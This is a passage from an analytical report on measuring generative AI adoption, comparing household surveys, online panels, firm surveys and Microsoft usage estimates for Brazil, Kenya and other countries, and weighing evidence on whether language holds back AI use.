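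In Brazil, GWI's 49.1% is close to the 47% in Cetic.br's panel, but the match is weak support for either figure because both surveys may attract the same sort of person. GWI's figure is more than 17 points above the household survey's rate, even though it covers only one product in one month and the household survey covers every generative AI tool.

The error could be larger in Kenya, where fewer people are online. A Kenyan who regularly answers web questionnaires is likely to be young, urban, well educated and fluent in written English. A British panel member may be much closer to the average British internet user. Comparisons based on online panels therefore tend to overstate use in poorer countries, and Kenya's first place may reflect who answers surveys there as much as who uses ChatGPT.

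Even if GWI's figure of 49.5% is exactly right for Kenyans who are online, it amounts to only about 17% of all Kenyans, given Microsoft's assumption that about 35% of the population used the internet. The 97.5% rate in the survey that Whitehead cites needs the same adjustment. That survey also asked about AI rather than one named chatbot, and Sebrae's results show that people report much more use when "AI" covers more than chatbots.

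Samples of internet users leave out offline people, who differ from the rest of the population in age, education and location. Of the 28 million Brazilians aged 10 and over who don't use the internet, 20 million have at most an elementary education and 16 million are aged 60 or over. In Mexico, INEGI's *ENDUTIH 2025* found that 88.9% of people in urban areas used the internet in 2025, compared with 75.2% in rural areas. Phone owners who ration their data are also unlikely to use it on questionnaires. In Brazil, 39% of phone owners had run out of data at least once in the previous three months.

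Surveys that cover many countries also tend to report a "global average". *Brasil se destaca no uso de inteligência artificial, aponta pesquisa* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that an Ipsos survey for Google puts Brazil above the global average for generative AI use. Such an average describes only the countries surveyed. If poor countries are missing or their samples consist mainly of graduates, a middle-income country could be above the average without using AI more than the world as a whole.

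### Official surveys outside Brazil

The best comparison for Brazil is with Spain, a rich country. Spain's statistics office, INE, found in 2025 that 37.9% of people aged 16 to 74 had used a generative AI tool. The equivalent figure for Brazil is 27% of everyone aged 10 and over, because INE's figure includes people who are offline and Brazil's better-known 32% does not. Spain's rate is about 1.4 times Brazil's. This ratio is approximate because Brazil's figure also includes children, who use AI more than average, and people over 74, who hardly use it.

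Official surveys in Mexico and Chile could also support this kind of comparison. INEGI's *ENDUTIH* (2026) sampled 65,057 dwellings and estimated that 104.9 million people, or 86.1% of those aged 6 and over, were online in 2025. Its sample is large enough to measure use separately in rural areas and among older people, the groups for which panels are least reliable. Chile's survey, published by the government's telecommunications office (Subtel, 2026), reports internet use by area, age and socioeconomic group.

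Breakdowns by socioeconomic group need the same care as national rates. Chile's survey divides the whole population into four groups based on the schooling and job of the head of the household. Brazil defines its classes differently, so use in Brazil's class C and in Chile's middle group wouldn't be directly comparable, even with identical questions.

### Use that people don't notice

Surveys miss generative AI use that people don't recognise as such. Someone who uses the assistant in WhatsApp to reword a message may think of it as part of WhatsApp and sincerely tell an interviewer that they have never used generative AI.

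People do overlook technology in this way. Cetic.br counts 157 million internet users in Brazil by its usual definition, and 163 million when it adds people who use the internet on a phone or use apps that need a connection. The number who overlook AI could be larger. About 35% of Brazilian internet users, or some 55 million people, said they hadn't used generative AI and gave not knowing about such tools as a reason. Many of them must use WhatsApp, since 92% of internet users send instant messages.

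The online panel suggests who is most likely to be affected. Overall, more people had used ChatGPT than WhatsApp's assistant. But among people who went online only by phone, 38% had used WhatsApp's assistant and 36% had used ChatGPT. Among those aged 60 and over, the figures were 31% and 25%. In classes D and E, both were 42%. These percentages are too high for the whole population, but the pattern is plausible, partly because WhatsApp's assistant may keep working after a data allowance runs out. Of the Brazilians whose data had run out, 41% could still use certain apps, such as those that operators sponsor.

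Even the panel probably missed generative AI use that people didn't notice. The "does not apply" entries suggest that Cetic.br first asked whether people used generative AI and then asked only the users about each product. If so, someone who didn't recognise WhatsApp's assistant as AI would never have reached the question about it. A survey would catch more of this use by asking everyone about something concrete, such as whether they had typed a question into WhatsApp and received an answer from the app itself.

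Surveys can also overcount users when people mistake other features for generative AI. Someone who has heard a lot about AI may report using generative AI because their phone has face unlock or a voice assistant that only sets alarms. Well-educated people are probably more likely to have heard that such features involve AI, while people with little schooling are more likely to use a chatbot without knowing what it is. Both mistakes would make the gap in use between the two groups look wider than it is.

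## Surveys of firms

Surveys of workers show whether people use AI, but not whether their employers have adopted it. In surveys of firms, an owner or manager answers that second question, and can also report what the business uses AI for or why it doesn't use it. The results depend on definitions even more than the results of household surveys and online panels do. In recent surveys, the share of American firms using AI ranges from 17% to 78%.

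### The World Bank's survey

For *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank surveyed 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. The Bank chose the firms from business registers and similar lists, and included only formal firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and certain services. The survey also covered Malaysia and Türkiye, but the Bank was still processing those results when it published the report.

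The table shows the share of firms that used chatbots such as ChatGPT and the share that used AI for automation. Automation means AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, or AI built into a firm's workflow. The figures for developing countries are simple averages, so Jordan counts as much as India.

| Firm size | Chatbots, six developing countries | Chatbots, United States | Automation, six developing countries | Automation, United States |
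|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 workers | 17% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% | 14% | 42% |
| All firms surveyed | 20% | 34% | 10% | 24% |

About one in six small firms in the six countries uses chatbots. The report's foreword puts the share at one in five, which is the rate for firms of all sizes. The foreword also describes the share as "only modestly below" the American one, which is fair for small firms. But among firms with 20 or more workers, American ones are nearly twice as likely to use chatbots and three times as likely to use AI for automation.

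Even the gap between small firms is uncertain, because the American sample is small. If half of its 392 firms had fewer than 20 workers, the 24% figure for those firms could be off by about six percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that differences in workers and in the mix of firms explain an important share of the gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe. In the World Bank's survey, firm size explains very little of the gap between the developing countries and the United States. The table implies that about 30% of firms in the developing countries have 20 or more workers, compared with 37% in the United States. If the developing countries had the American mix of firm sizes, their rate of chatbot use would rise only from 20% to about 21%.

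Rates also vary among the six countries in the average. The World Bank reports that rates in Kenya and Nigeria are similar to the American rate, while those in India, Jordan, Mexico and Thailand are lower. If the chatbot rate were 34% in both Kenya and Nigeria, it would average only 13% in the other four. English may help Kenyan and Nigerian firms, since it is the main language of formal business there, but it is also widely used in Indian business.

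The Bank asked firms when they had first used any kind of AI. Based on their answers, the share that had done so in Kenya and Nigeria rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025. The increase was certainly large, but the estimate of its size depends on managers' memories. The 40% includes firms that tried AI and then gave it up.

In Latin America and Southeast Asia, only Mexico and Thailand have results so far. *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in an Emerging Economy*, a study of manufacturers in Colombia, describes information on AI adoption in Latin America as minimal.

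### What firms use AI for, and why others don't

Firms mostly use AI to search for information, write and translate. Some also use it to analyse data, deal with customers or write software. AI use is most common in information technology, communications and professional services.

A firm needs very little technology to start using AI. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone. Across the six developing countries, nearly nine in ten small firms use text messages or messaging apps for business, although only about three in ten of their workers use a computer every day.

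Firms that didn't use AI had to choose one main reason, and the most common were lack of knowledge and cost. The best-known chatbots have free versions, but some managers may not know this, and others may be thinking of the cost of training, mobile data or custom software. Paying can also be difficult because firms in some countries struggle to get foreign currency or a credit card that foreign AI companies accept.

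The reasons the World Bank lists don't include having no use for AI. In Brazil's household survey, lack of interest or need was the most common reason people gave. If managers had no such option, some who saw no use for AI may have chosen lack of knowledge instead. A training programme would do little for managers who have looked at ChatGPT and found no use for it in their business.

AI use is more common among better-managed firms. The Bank scored firms on practices such as setting targets and checking whether staff meet them. It describes firms with above-median scores as 17% more likely to use AI, but its method measures the difference in percentage points. A gap of 17 percentage points is much larger than a 17% increase, because most firms in the six countries don't use AI.

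The same confusion makes the link with productivity look much stronger than it is. According to the report, a 1% rise in output per worker goes with a 1.2% rise in the likelihood of using AI. But the underlying estimate implies that a firm twice as productive as another is less than one percentage point more likely to use it.

### Why a survey of investors' companies finds 40%

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, surveyed more than 2,200 firms in over 85 countries in June 2025. About 40% used AI, according to the World Bank's *How AI travels*. That is twice the rate of chatbot use in the Bank's own survey, even though the IFC's survey took place earlier.

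The IFC surveyed only companies that it had backed directly or through private equity and venture capital funds. Such funds look for young companies that could grow fast, many of which are technology companies. Among firms founded before 2000, 10% used AI, compared with more than half of those founded after 2015. The rate was 64% for firms that described their industry as mainly technology, 86% for educational technology firms, and 16% for non-digital firms.

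These rates imply that about half of the companies surveyed were digital. If digital firms made up only 5% of a country's businesses, the same rates would put the national figure at about 18%, close to the World Bank's 20% for chatbots. The match may be partly luck, since the surveys define AI use differently, but it shows that the choice of companies alone could explain the higher figure.

The IFC also counted companies that put AI into the products they sell. About 7% used it only in that way, so around 33% used AI in their own operations.

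An investor's portfolio is also a poor basis for comparing regions. In the IFC's survey, AI use was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East, while about half of the firms in Latin America used it. In the World Bank's survey, however, firms in Kenya and Nigeria used AI more than those in Mexico. The IFC may have backed more software companies in Latin America than in Africa, which could explain the difference.

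### What counts as using AI

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) gives a benchmark for rich countries. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Overall, 69% said their firms used some form of AI, with shares ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States.

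That 69% covers every kind of AI, so comparing it with the World Bank's 20%, which covers only chatbots, would overstate how much more likely firms in rich countries are to use AI. The closest match in the executive survey is generating text with language models, which 41% of firms did. On that basis, firms in the four rich countries are about twice as likely to use AI.

Other surveys of American firms produce much lower figures than 78%. In the World Bank's survey, about 40% of American firms had used some kind of AI by 2025. The US Census Bureau's rate was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The Census Bureau has defined AI use narrowly. In May 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, according to *The Emerging AI ’Révolution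 Tranquille’ in America* (2025), so a bakery that used ChatGPT to draft a job advert might reasonably have answered no.

Kenya's rate of about 40% is twice the US rate reported by the Census Bureau, half the one reported by executives, and equal to the one reported by the World Bank. Only the World Bank comparison uses the same question in both countries.

Firms that answer "yes" can also differ widely in how they use AI, from one free account to a rebuilt production process. The OECD's 2026 survey of small and medium-sized firms found that 61% used AI but classed 76% as early-stage adopters, according to Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs*. Even in the four rich countries, senior executives personally used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average.

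The World Bank measured this difference with an index of sophistication. A firm scores higher if it uses agents or automation, applies AI to advanced tasks or to several parts of the business, or has a customised tool. The index is scaled so that large American firms score 100. The gap between the United States and the developing countries is 13 points for small firms and 48 points for larger ones. The index is a better measure of how far AI has changed businesses than the chatbot rate, although the scores depend on how the Bank combined these criteria.

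### What firms expect

The World Bank also asked firms how much more they would produce in three years because of AI if they kept the same number of workers. In the scenario they thought most likely, firms in the developing countries expected to produce 11% more, and American firms 7% more. The developing-country firms were less certain. Their average forecast ranged from 2% if AI developed slowly to 21% if it developed quickly, compared with 3% to 8% for American firms.

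Firms in both groups expected AI to increase their staff by 6% or 7% on average. The American executives in the four-country survey instead forecast that AI would cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years and raise productivity by only 2.3%.

When two surveys of firms in the same country give conflicting results about whether AI will add or remove jobs, neither is a reliable forecast. Managers' optimism in Kenya or Thailand may still matter, because those who expect large gains are more likely to spend money on AI. Studies that measure output are needed to show whether the gains appear.

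### Businesses outside the sample

According to the World Bank, almost 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. The Bank's survey leaves out the self-employed, firms with fewer than five workers, farms and all informal businesses. It therefore covers the employers of well under half the workforce in a typical one of these countries.

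The omission also distorts comparisons between countries. Most American businesses with five workers are formal, so the survey covers fairly ordinary firms there. In Nigeria, a formal firm of that size is less typical, and its owner is likely to be better educated and better connected than most business owners. A finding that Nigerian firms match American ones may therefore rest on comparing unusually advantaged Nigerian firms with ordinary American ones.

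Informal businesses also use AI. The rates in Brazil's household survey imply that about 19% of informal workers with internet access had used generative AI for work, compared with 28% of formal workers. Adding informal businesses to a firm survey would therefore probably lower the share of businesses using AI, but it would also count many users the survey now misses. Brazil is richer and better connected than Kenya or Nigeria, so the rates in those countries could be much lower.

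### Staff who use AI on their own phones

A manager may not know that a sales assistant uses ChatGPT to answer customers, especially if the assistant uses a personal phone. Some workers also have a reason not to tell the manager, such as a ban on chatbots or a fear of being given more work.

Even a small amount of AI use that managers do not notice can make a large difference to the results of a firm survey. Suppose one worker in ten uses AI for work, and these workers are spread randomly across firms. The chance that a firm has at least one user is 41% with five workers, 79% with 15 and more than 99% with 50. If managers knew about all this use and counted it, most firms in the survey would be recorded as AI users.

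Workers who use AI tend to cluster in the same firms, so the true chances are lower than in this example. Reported use rises with firm size partly because a larger firm has more people who might use AI, even if each is no more likely to use it than someone in a smaller firm.

Managers probably miss more of their workers' AI use in developing countries. A firm in Lagos whose workers use free chatbots on their own phones has no record of that use, unlike an American company that buys AI accounts for its staff. A survey may also overstate use by counting a company as a user when hardly anyone opens the accounts it bought.

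Interviewing workers as well as managers would show how large these errors are. In a companion to the executive survey, about 3,000 American employees reported using AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, about as much as American executives did, according to NBER.

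## Does language hold back use?

The economist Daniel Mahler argues in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) that people in many poor countries may use generative AI less because it works badly in their languages. Models are less accurate in languages with little web text, so their speakers get less out of a chatbot, and presumably fewer of them use one.

Each step in the argument is plausible, but it is hard to prove that language holds back use, because countries whose languages have little digital text also tend to have lower incomes, less schooling and fewer people online. Any of these could explain low use even if language had no effect.

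### Scores in different languages

Researchers usually measure a model's skill in a language with exam questions translated from English. One such test, MMLU-ProX, covers 29 languages. Daepp and Slaughter, who studied Bing Copilot chats from 2024, averaged 15 models' scores on this test. The models answered 64.6% of questions correctly in languages of the Americas and Europe, 58.1% in languages of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in the test's five African languages.

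Newer models have closed the gap with English in some languages. On MMLU, an older exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) scored 70% in English and about 50% in Japanese, according to Microsoft. GPT-4o (2024) scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese. On a harder version of the exam, GPT-5 (2025) did slightly better in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%).

Japanese has a lot of text online, so models' progress in Japanese is a poor guide to their progress in Hausa or Khmer. For models up to May 2026, Microsoft cites MMMLU, a version of the exam in 14 languages. The only African languages it includes are Swahili and Yoruba, and the only Southeast Asian one is Indonesian. Thai, Vietnamese, Lao, Khmer, Burmese and Tagalog are missing. Microsoft's chart also averages scores across the 14 languages, which could hide a serious weakness in one of them. A model that scored 90% in 13 languages and 60% in Yoruba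 would average 88%.

Even a model that scored well on a multiple-choice exam in Yoruba might not be a useful chatbot, because the exam doesn't test whether it can write a clear paragraph. Translated exam questions are also more formal than the way people write to a chatbot. The exams don't test whether a model can understand, for example, a farmer's voice note that describes a sick goat in a mix of two languages.

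### Paying more for the same answer

Models process text in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A common English word is often one token, but a word in Amharic or Burmese may take several, because developers choose tokens to suit the text they have, most of which is in other languages.

AI companies usually charge developers by the token. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in Amharic. A company in Addis Ababa that builds a tutoring service then pays three times as much for each Amharic answer. The answer also takes longer to generate, and the model can consider only a third as much Amharic text at once.

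The extra tokens raise costs mainly for organisations that build services, not for people who use a free chatbot. They don't use more mobile data either, since the phone sends and receives ordinary text. Falling prices can also outweigh the extra tokens. If the price per token fell by 90%, the Amharic answer would cost less than a third of what the English one used to cost. And because token counts depend on how each model splits text, a ratio between languages measured on an old model may be wrong for a new one.

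### Which language people type in

Daepp and Slaughter found that in Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of Copilot users who wrote mainly in English in 2024 tended to be higher than the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas it was generally lower, so many people who could have used English chose another language. African languages were almost absent from the chats.

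People who would rather have written in Swahili or Bengali may have switched to English to get better answers. But Copilot users weren't typical of their countries. In a country where 20% of people know English and 2% use Copilot, nearly all the users may know English if they are mostly students and office workers.

Many users would also have reason to write in English even if Copilot were excellent in their own language. Schoolwork was the leading use in most countries, and a Ghanaian pupil with English textbooks will probably ask about them in English. This explains less of the English use in Indonesia or Thailand, where most schools teach in the national language.

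The sample also leaves out anyone with fewer than five conversations. It would therefore miss the kind of person the language argument is about, such as someone who tried Copilot twice in Hausa, got poor answers and gave up.

Daepp and Slaughter then compared how often people used each language with its average MMLU-ProX score. People generally used languages that scored below about 65 less than one-hundredth as often as English. Above 65, use tended to rise with the score. People seem to use a chatbot in their own language only once it works well enough in that language.

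However, the sample's design could produce much of this pattern. The sample included at most 250 users per country, so a language spoken in only one country can't have many more than 250 users, no matter how well the chatbot handles it. If half of the 54,841 users wrote mainly in English, 250 users would be 0.9% of the English total. Spanish and French can rise well above that because they are the main languages of many countries, and they also have plenty of text to train on. Arabic is a fairer test because it is also the main language of many countries, but people used it less than one-hundredth as often as English.

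The figure of 65 is an average over 15 models, not Copilot's own score, so it isn't a fixed standard either. Because it is slightly above the average for the languages of the Americas and Europe, the rising part of the curve probably depends on a small number of mostly European languages. A 2026 model might well score above 65 in Swahili without a sudden increase in how many people use it in Swahili.

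### Comparing countries by language

Misra and colleagues made the only estimate of how much language lowers national use rates. They sorted countries by dominant language and compared their AI User Share, Microsoft's estimate of AI use based on Windows computers. In 2025, the average was 9.9% in countries whose dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% in the rest.

The two groups also differ in wealth and internet access, so the gap of 11.4 percentage points does not measure the effect of language. When Misra and colleagues adjusted for GDP per person, access to electricity, internet access and age structure, the gap shrank to 2.1 points, so these differences account for more than four-fifths of the original gap.

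The adjusted estimate implies that use in the low-resource countries would rise from 10.0% to 12.1% if their languages were better resourced and nothing else changed. The claim that language lowers use by about 20% comes from this estimate. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects uncertainty from chance, runs from 4% to 38%.

Misra and colleagues also tried three other methods:

| Method | Estimated gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
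|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a separate model of AI use | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

Two of the four intervals barely include zero. All four estimates are fairly similar, but this is weak confirmation because they use the same countries and data, so a fault in the data would affect them all.

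### How few countries the estimate depends on

Weighting makes the comparison fairer by giving more weight to countries that resemble the low-resource group. Norway should get almost no weight because it is so much richer than Malawi or Laos, while a poor country with a high-resource language can count as several countries. A few countries may therefore largely determine the result.

Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size:

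effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If 100 countries all have a weight of 1, the effective size is 100. If ten of them have a weight of 9 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1, the effective size is about 12. The roughly 100 comparison countries in the study by Misra and colleagues have an effective size of 21.

Many of the countries with the most weight are probably in Africa, where 29 countries share four regional averages in Misra and colleagues' table of AI User Share. Benin, Mali and Nigeria count as high-resource, and Burkina Faso and Niger as low-resource, but the table lists the same rate, 8.71%, for all five. Comparing the high-resource countries with the low-resource ones therefore gives a language effect of zero, whatever the true effect is.

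This probably pulls the estimated gap towards zero. It also makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the calculation counts 12 West African countries that share one value as 12 separate observations. The East African average, which covers mostly low-resource countries, is 2.3 points below the West African one. That difference is about as large as the estimated effect of language, and it could have many causes other than language, including war in Sudan and Somalia.

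### Labels that don't match

The odd country labels are another problem. Benin is classed as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French was the language of government in both when most of today's adults went to school. Angola and Mozambique are also split, although Portuguese is official in both. The Philippines and South Africa are low-resource and Nigeria is high-resource, although English is official in all three.

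The AI model used to identify each country's dominant language seems to have chosen the official language for some countries and a local one for others. If these mistakes were random, they would make the estimated gap too small, because each group would include countries that belong in the other. Misra and colleagues report similar or larger gaps when they classified countries in other ways, which is somewhat reassuring.

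But the mistakes may not be random. If the model tended to pick French or Portuguese where more people speak those languages, the labels would partly measure schooling. The adjustment doesn't include education, literacy or digital skills. A country where few adults finished secondary school may have both a low-resource label and low AI use, and the difference in use would then look like an effect of language.

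Computer ownership, which Microsoft uses in its estimates, is another possible cause of the gap. If low-resource countries have fewer computers than other countries with similar incomes and internet access, their estimated AI use will be lower even if their computer users use AI just as much.

Comparisons between individual countries are also inconclusive. Microsoft names Laos as a country where language holds back use, and its usage rate was 6.0% in the first half of 2025. Bangladesh is slightly richer and its main language, Bengali, is in the middle language class, but its rate was only 6.5%. Viet Nam's rate was higher than that of the Philippines, although English is an official language only in the Philippines.

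Misra and colleagues' results are consistent with either a moderate or a very small effect of language on use, and they suggest that income and infrastructure matter considerably more. These results don't justify their conclusion that the only solution is to build better training data for low-resource languages.

### People who know English and people who can't read

Better models in local languages would most help people who can read their own language but not English, French or another well-served language. Such models would make little difference to people who read English well, and a model that writes better Chichewa wouldn't do much for a Malawian who can't read.

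The size of that group depends on how schools teach. In Viet Nam and Indonesia, most people learn to read in the national language, so better text answers in that language could reach tens of millions of people. In countries where children learn to read mainly in English or French, many people who can read already know a language that chatbots handle well. People who cannot read would need a chatbot that understands speech in their own language, which written exams do not test.

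Suppose that, of 100 adults in a town, 30 read English, 25 read only the local language and 45 can't read well in any language. Ten of the English readers use a chatbot. A chatbot that wrote better in the local language could attract some of the 25, and a good voice assistant could also reach some of the 45. But neither would help anyone who can't afford a phone or mobile data.

Bilingual people also make the effect of language harder to measure. A Tanzanian student who uses ChatGPT in English for coursework counts as a user, even if poor answers in Swahili keep her from asking it about her health or her family's business. Language then reduces how much she uses it without changing the use rate. Misra and colleagues measured only whether people used AI, so they would miss this effect.

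The chats donated by Pakistanis include many requests for Urdu–English translation, which suggests that language barriers can also increase use. People who deal with employers or officials in a second language may need a chatbot more than others do, if it handles both languages well enough.

### Did better Asian-language models raise use?

If language holds back use, people should use AI more when models improve in their language. Microsoft argues that this is happening in Asia, which has 12 of the 15 economies where AI User Share grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. It says a key driver of this growth is better support for local languages, together with the ability to handle images and speech.

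The table shows some of the 15, with Indonesia and the United States for comparison.

| Country | Working-age people using AI, first half of 2025 | Relative increase by early 2026 | Increase in percentage points | Main language in the 14-language exam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 43% | 11.2 | Yes |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 36% | 3.3 | No |
| Japan | 16.7% | 34% | 5.7 | Yes |
| Laos | 6.0% | 31% | 1.9 | No |
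| El Salvador | 14.6% | 26% | 3.7 | Yes |
| Viet Nam | 21.2% | 25% | 5.3 | No |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 21% | 2.4 | Yes |
| United States | 26.3% | 19% | 5.0 | English is the baseline |

The exam scores that Microsoft cites cover 14 languages, but only three of these 15 fast-growing countries (South Korea, Japan and El Salvador) have a main language among them. Models may well have improved in Thai and Lao too, but the scores don't cover those languages. They do cover Indonesian, yet use in Indonesia grew only slightly faster than in the United States.

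El Salvador and Russia are also among the 15, although models have long worked well in Spanish and Russian. Something other than language probably increased use there, and may have done so in Asia too. Low starting points also make some of the growth look large. Use in Laos grew 31%, but that added fewer than two users per 100 working-age people.

South Korea best supports Microsoft's argument. OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean, in August 2025. South Korea's rate of AI use then rose from 25.9% in the first half of the year to 30.7% in the second, while the American rate rose from 26.3% to 28.3%. South Korea's rate rose another 3.5 points in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. Thailand's rate rose one point that quarter, to 13.4%.

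But GPT-5 also brought improvements unrelated to Korean, and South Koreans may have adopted those faster than Americans did. Microsoft mentions other possible causes of Asia's growth, such as widespread smartphones, positive attitudes to AI and, in Japan, new national policies. It also reports that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to the software site GitHub than a year earlier, compared with a 78% increase worldwide. This is weak evidence about language, because AI coding tools improved everywhere and developers in Japan use the same programming languages as developers elsewhere.

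Misra and colleagues found no sign that the gap between low-resource countries and others narrowed from 2024 to 2025. The estimated change was 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's claim about Asia, because Misra and colleagues class Japanese as high-resource and Korean and Thai as mid-resource. Faster growth in Japan, South Korea and Thailand would therefore widen the gap they measured, even if better language skills caused all of that growth.

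Researchers could test the claim more directly with chat records. If a model's improved Thai brought in new users, many of them should write in Thai, and the share of messages in Thai should rise soon after the improvement. If most new users in Thailand wrote in English, the improvement would be an unlikely cause. OpenAI and Microsoft have the records needed to check this, and Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment.

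Researchers could also compare languages in which a model improved a lot with languages in which it hardly improved in the same release. Suppose that in the months after the release, use grew by 10% where the model had improved a lot in the local language and by 4% where it had hardly improved. The six-percentage-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of the language improvement only if use had been growing equally fast in both groups beforehand and no local campaign or price cut came at the same time.

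A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give a few thousand Khmer speakers the same app, but give half of them a model that is better in Khmer and otherwise as similar as possible. They could then count how many in each group still used the app after three months. Including people who had never used a chatbot would matter most, because existing users have already found a way around the language barrier.

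## Is use outside rich countries undercounted?

Microsoft estimated that 15.6% of working-age Brazilians used generative AI in the first half of 2025. GWI's online panel put monthly use of ChatGPT alone at 49.1% of Brazilian internet users. Microsoft's estimate would place Brazil well behind most rich countries, while GWI's would place it ahead of nearly all of them. Kemp (2026), who compiles the reports that publish GWI's figures, argues that internet users in less-developed economies tend to use AI more than the global average.

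### Brazil measured four ways

The table converts four figures for Brazil to approximate shares of the working-age population.

| Source | Published figure | What counts as use | Share of working-age Brazilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in Misra and colleagues | 15.6% of people aged 15 to 64 (18.3% of the connected population) | Visiting any of 19 AI services, late 2024 to mid-2025 | 16% |
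| World Bank, in Liu and colleagues | 236 million visits | Visiting ChatGPT's website in April 2025 | About 21% |
| Household survey by Cetic.br | 32% of internet users aged 10 and over | Having used any generative AI tool, no stated period | About 30% |
| GWI's panel, in PhilSTAR Life | 49.1% of internet users aged 16 and over | Using ChatGPT in the past month, second quarter of 2025 | About 45% |

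The World Bank row is the roughest estimate because Liu and colleagues published Brazil's visits but not its users. ChatGPT users in upper-middle-income countries averaged 7.8 visits that month, so Brazil's 236 million visits would mean about 30 million users. The household row uses the survey's rates by age to leave out children and people over 64. The panel row allows for the one in ten working-age Brazilians who are offline.

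The published figures from Microsoft and the household survey differ by 16 percentage points. Using the same population for both removes about two of those points. The period over which use is counted matters more, because about 78% of AI users in a separate Cetic.br survey had used the tools at least once a month. Counting only that share of users would lower the household rate from 30% to about 23%. Microsoft's data also start a few months earlier, which probably accounts for another point.

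That leaves about 22% in Cetic.br's survey against 16% in Microsoft's data. Part of this difference may arise because a person who has used only the assistant in WhatsApp could answer yes to Cetic.br but wouldn't appear in Microsoft's data. The rest is unexplained. Microsoft may add too little for phone use, or its rule about infrequent users may matter more than it seems. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) points out that Microsoft doesn't clearly say whether its 90-minute minimum refers to all activity or only to time on AI websites. If it means time on AI websites, Microsoft counts only fairly heavy users, and its rate should be well below the survey's.

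GWI's figure is much harder to reconcile with the household survey. It covers only ChatGPT use in one month, so it should be lower than the household survey's figure for any use of generative AI. The household survey implies that about 33% of internet users aged 16 to 64 had used a generative AI tool. If 78% of them used one monthly, and 81% of those monthly users used ChatGPT, as in Cetic.br's own online panel, the comparable rate is about 21%. GWI's rate is 28 points higher, more than twice as high. The two surveys took place at about the same time, so most of the difference must come from who took part and how they answered.

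GWI's rate for Brazil also rose surprisingly fast. It was 39.7% in the edition published in July 2025, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global rankings for ChatGPT use* (2025), and 49.1% in the October edition. That is a 24% increase between quarterly editions, whereas Semrush's estimate of ChatGPT's users worldwide rose by 42% in a full year.

The household survey's figure may be a few points too low, so probably between 20% and 30% of working-age Brazilians were using generative AI monthly in mid-2025. That range would make Microsoft's figure too low and GWI's much too high.

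### Kenya

Microsoft estimates that 7.8% of working-age people in Kenya use AI, or 21.7% of the connected population. GWI's estimate is 49.5% of internet users. Only about 36% of Kenyans were online in the data Microsoft used, so GWI's figure amounts to about 18% of the population. Most of the gap between 7.8% and 49.5% therefore comes from measuring different populations. But for the same population, GWI's rate is still 2.3 times Microsoft's, even though it covers only ChatGPT.

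The World Bank's tables give no figure for Kenya, but Kenya isn't among the 30 economies with the most ChatGPT traffic, so it had fewer than 36 million visits in April 2025. At 8.2 visits per user, the average for lower-middle-income countries, that is at most 4.4 million users. GWI's rate implies about six million users of working age. Phone apps, which website data mostly miss, could account for the difference.

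In Brazil, the household survey suggests that GWI's rate is too high by a factor of about 2.3. If GWI overstates use by the same factor in Kenya, the true rate there is about 8% of the population, almost exactly Microsoft's estimate. If GWI's Kenyan rate is right, Microsoft's estimate misses more than half of the country's users. These three sources can't show which estimate is closer, but a Kenyan household survey like Brazil's could.

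### The level of use and the gap between countries

Microsoft's estimates almost certainly understate AI use worldwide. Its rate for early 2026 means that about 950 million working-age people used at least one of the AI services it tracks. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone, which Kemp converts to about 1.15 billion monthly users. China, where people mostly use other chatbots, had about another 600 million users. Some of these people are under 15 or over 64, and some have several accounts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

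(Kemp's own world total of 2.42 billion is probably too high. He found that about 63% of visitors to chatbot sites visited only ChatGPT, and counted the other 37% as people who don't use it. Many of them must use both ChatGPT and another chatbot.)

An undercount of the level doesn't show that the gap between rich and poor countries is overstated. That depends on whether a measure misses a larger share of users in poor countries:

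true ratio of rich to poor = measured ratio × (1 − share of users missed in the poor country) ÷ (1 − share of users missed in the rich country)

Suppose the measured rates are 30% in a rich country and 15% in a poor one. If the measure misses a third of users in both, the true rates are 45% and 22.5%. The ratio is still two, but the true gap is 22.5 percentage points instead of 15. If the measure misses a third of users in the rich country and half in the poor one, the true rates are 45% and 30%. The ratio falls to 1.5, but the gap is still 15 points.

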